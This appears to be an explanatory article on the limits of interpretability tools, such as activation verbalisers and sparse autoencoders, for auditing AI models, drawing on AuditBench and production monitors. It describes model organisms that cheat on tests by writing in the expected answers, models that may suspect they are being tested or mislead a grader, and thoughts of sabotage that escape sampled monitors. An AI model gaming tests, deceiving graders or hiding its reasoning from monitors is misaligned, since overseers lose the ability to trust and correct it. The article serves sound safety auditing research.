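The agent was part of the problem. One model organism cheats on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming in it, but the agent then asked generic questions about coding. In another organism, which is sceptical of AI regulation, features about governance pointed the agent in the right direction, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. The verbaliser raised the number to 14, and two tools that don't use internals raised it to 15. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, and Fraser-Taliente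 and colleagues used a stronger one.

AuditBench tests how well an agent generates hypotheses. The agent may submit ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, so wrong guesses carry no penalty. Every model organism has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would lead an agent to accuse a harmless model, or what an auditor should conclude when the agent finds nothing. Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour 42 per cent of the time.

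### Hypotheses and claims

Verbalisers and sparse autoencoders can meet a lower standard when they are used only to suggest hypotheses. The researchers confirmed the verbaliser's hypothesis about mistranslated training examples by other means, so its recall and false-alarm rate didn't matter.

An internal reading needs stronger validation when a safety case has no other evidence for a claim. If the only evidence that Opus 4.6 did not suspect a test is that the verbaliser's output never mentioned one, the auditor needs to know how often the verbaliser detects such a suspicion when it is present. The blackmail scenario suggests that it can miss a good deal. If the claim is that Mythos Preview meant to mislead its grader, the auditor needs to know how often the verbaliser's output describes motives in a model that has none. Nobody has measured either rate. The steering experiments on Sonnet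 4.5 come closer to supporting a claim because their result is an observable change in behaviour, but the auditor still has to rule out side effects.

The compute a verbaliser needs also limits what it could support. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A monitor that samples only some tokens can miss a brief thought of sabotage, just as the 50-token rule can miss a suspicion.

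Pressure to rely on such tools is nevertheless growing. In the December 2026 statement of his team's priorities, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read this reasoning have less to examine. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, have also made people want to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
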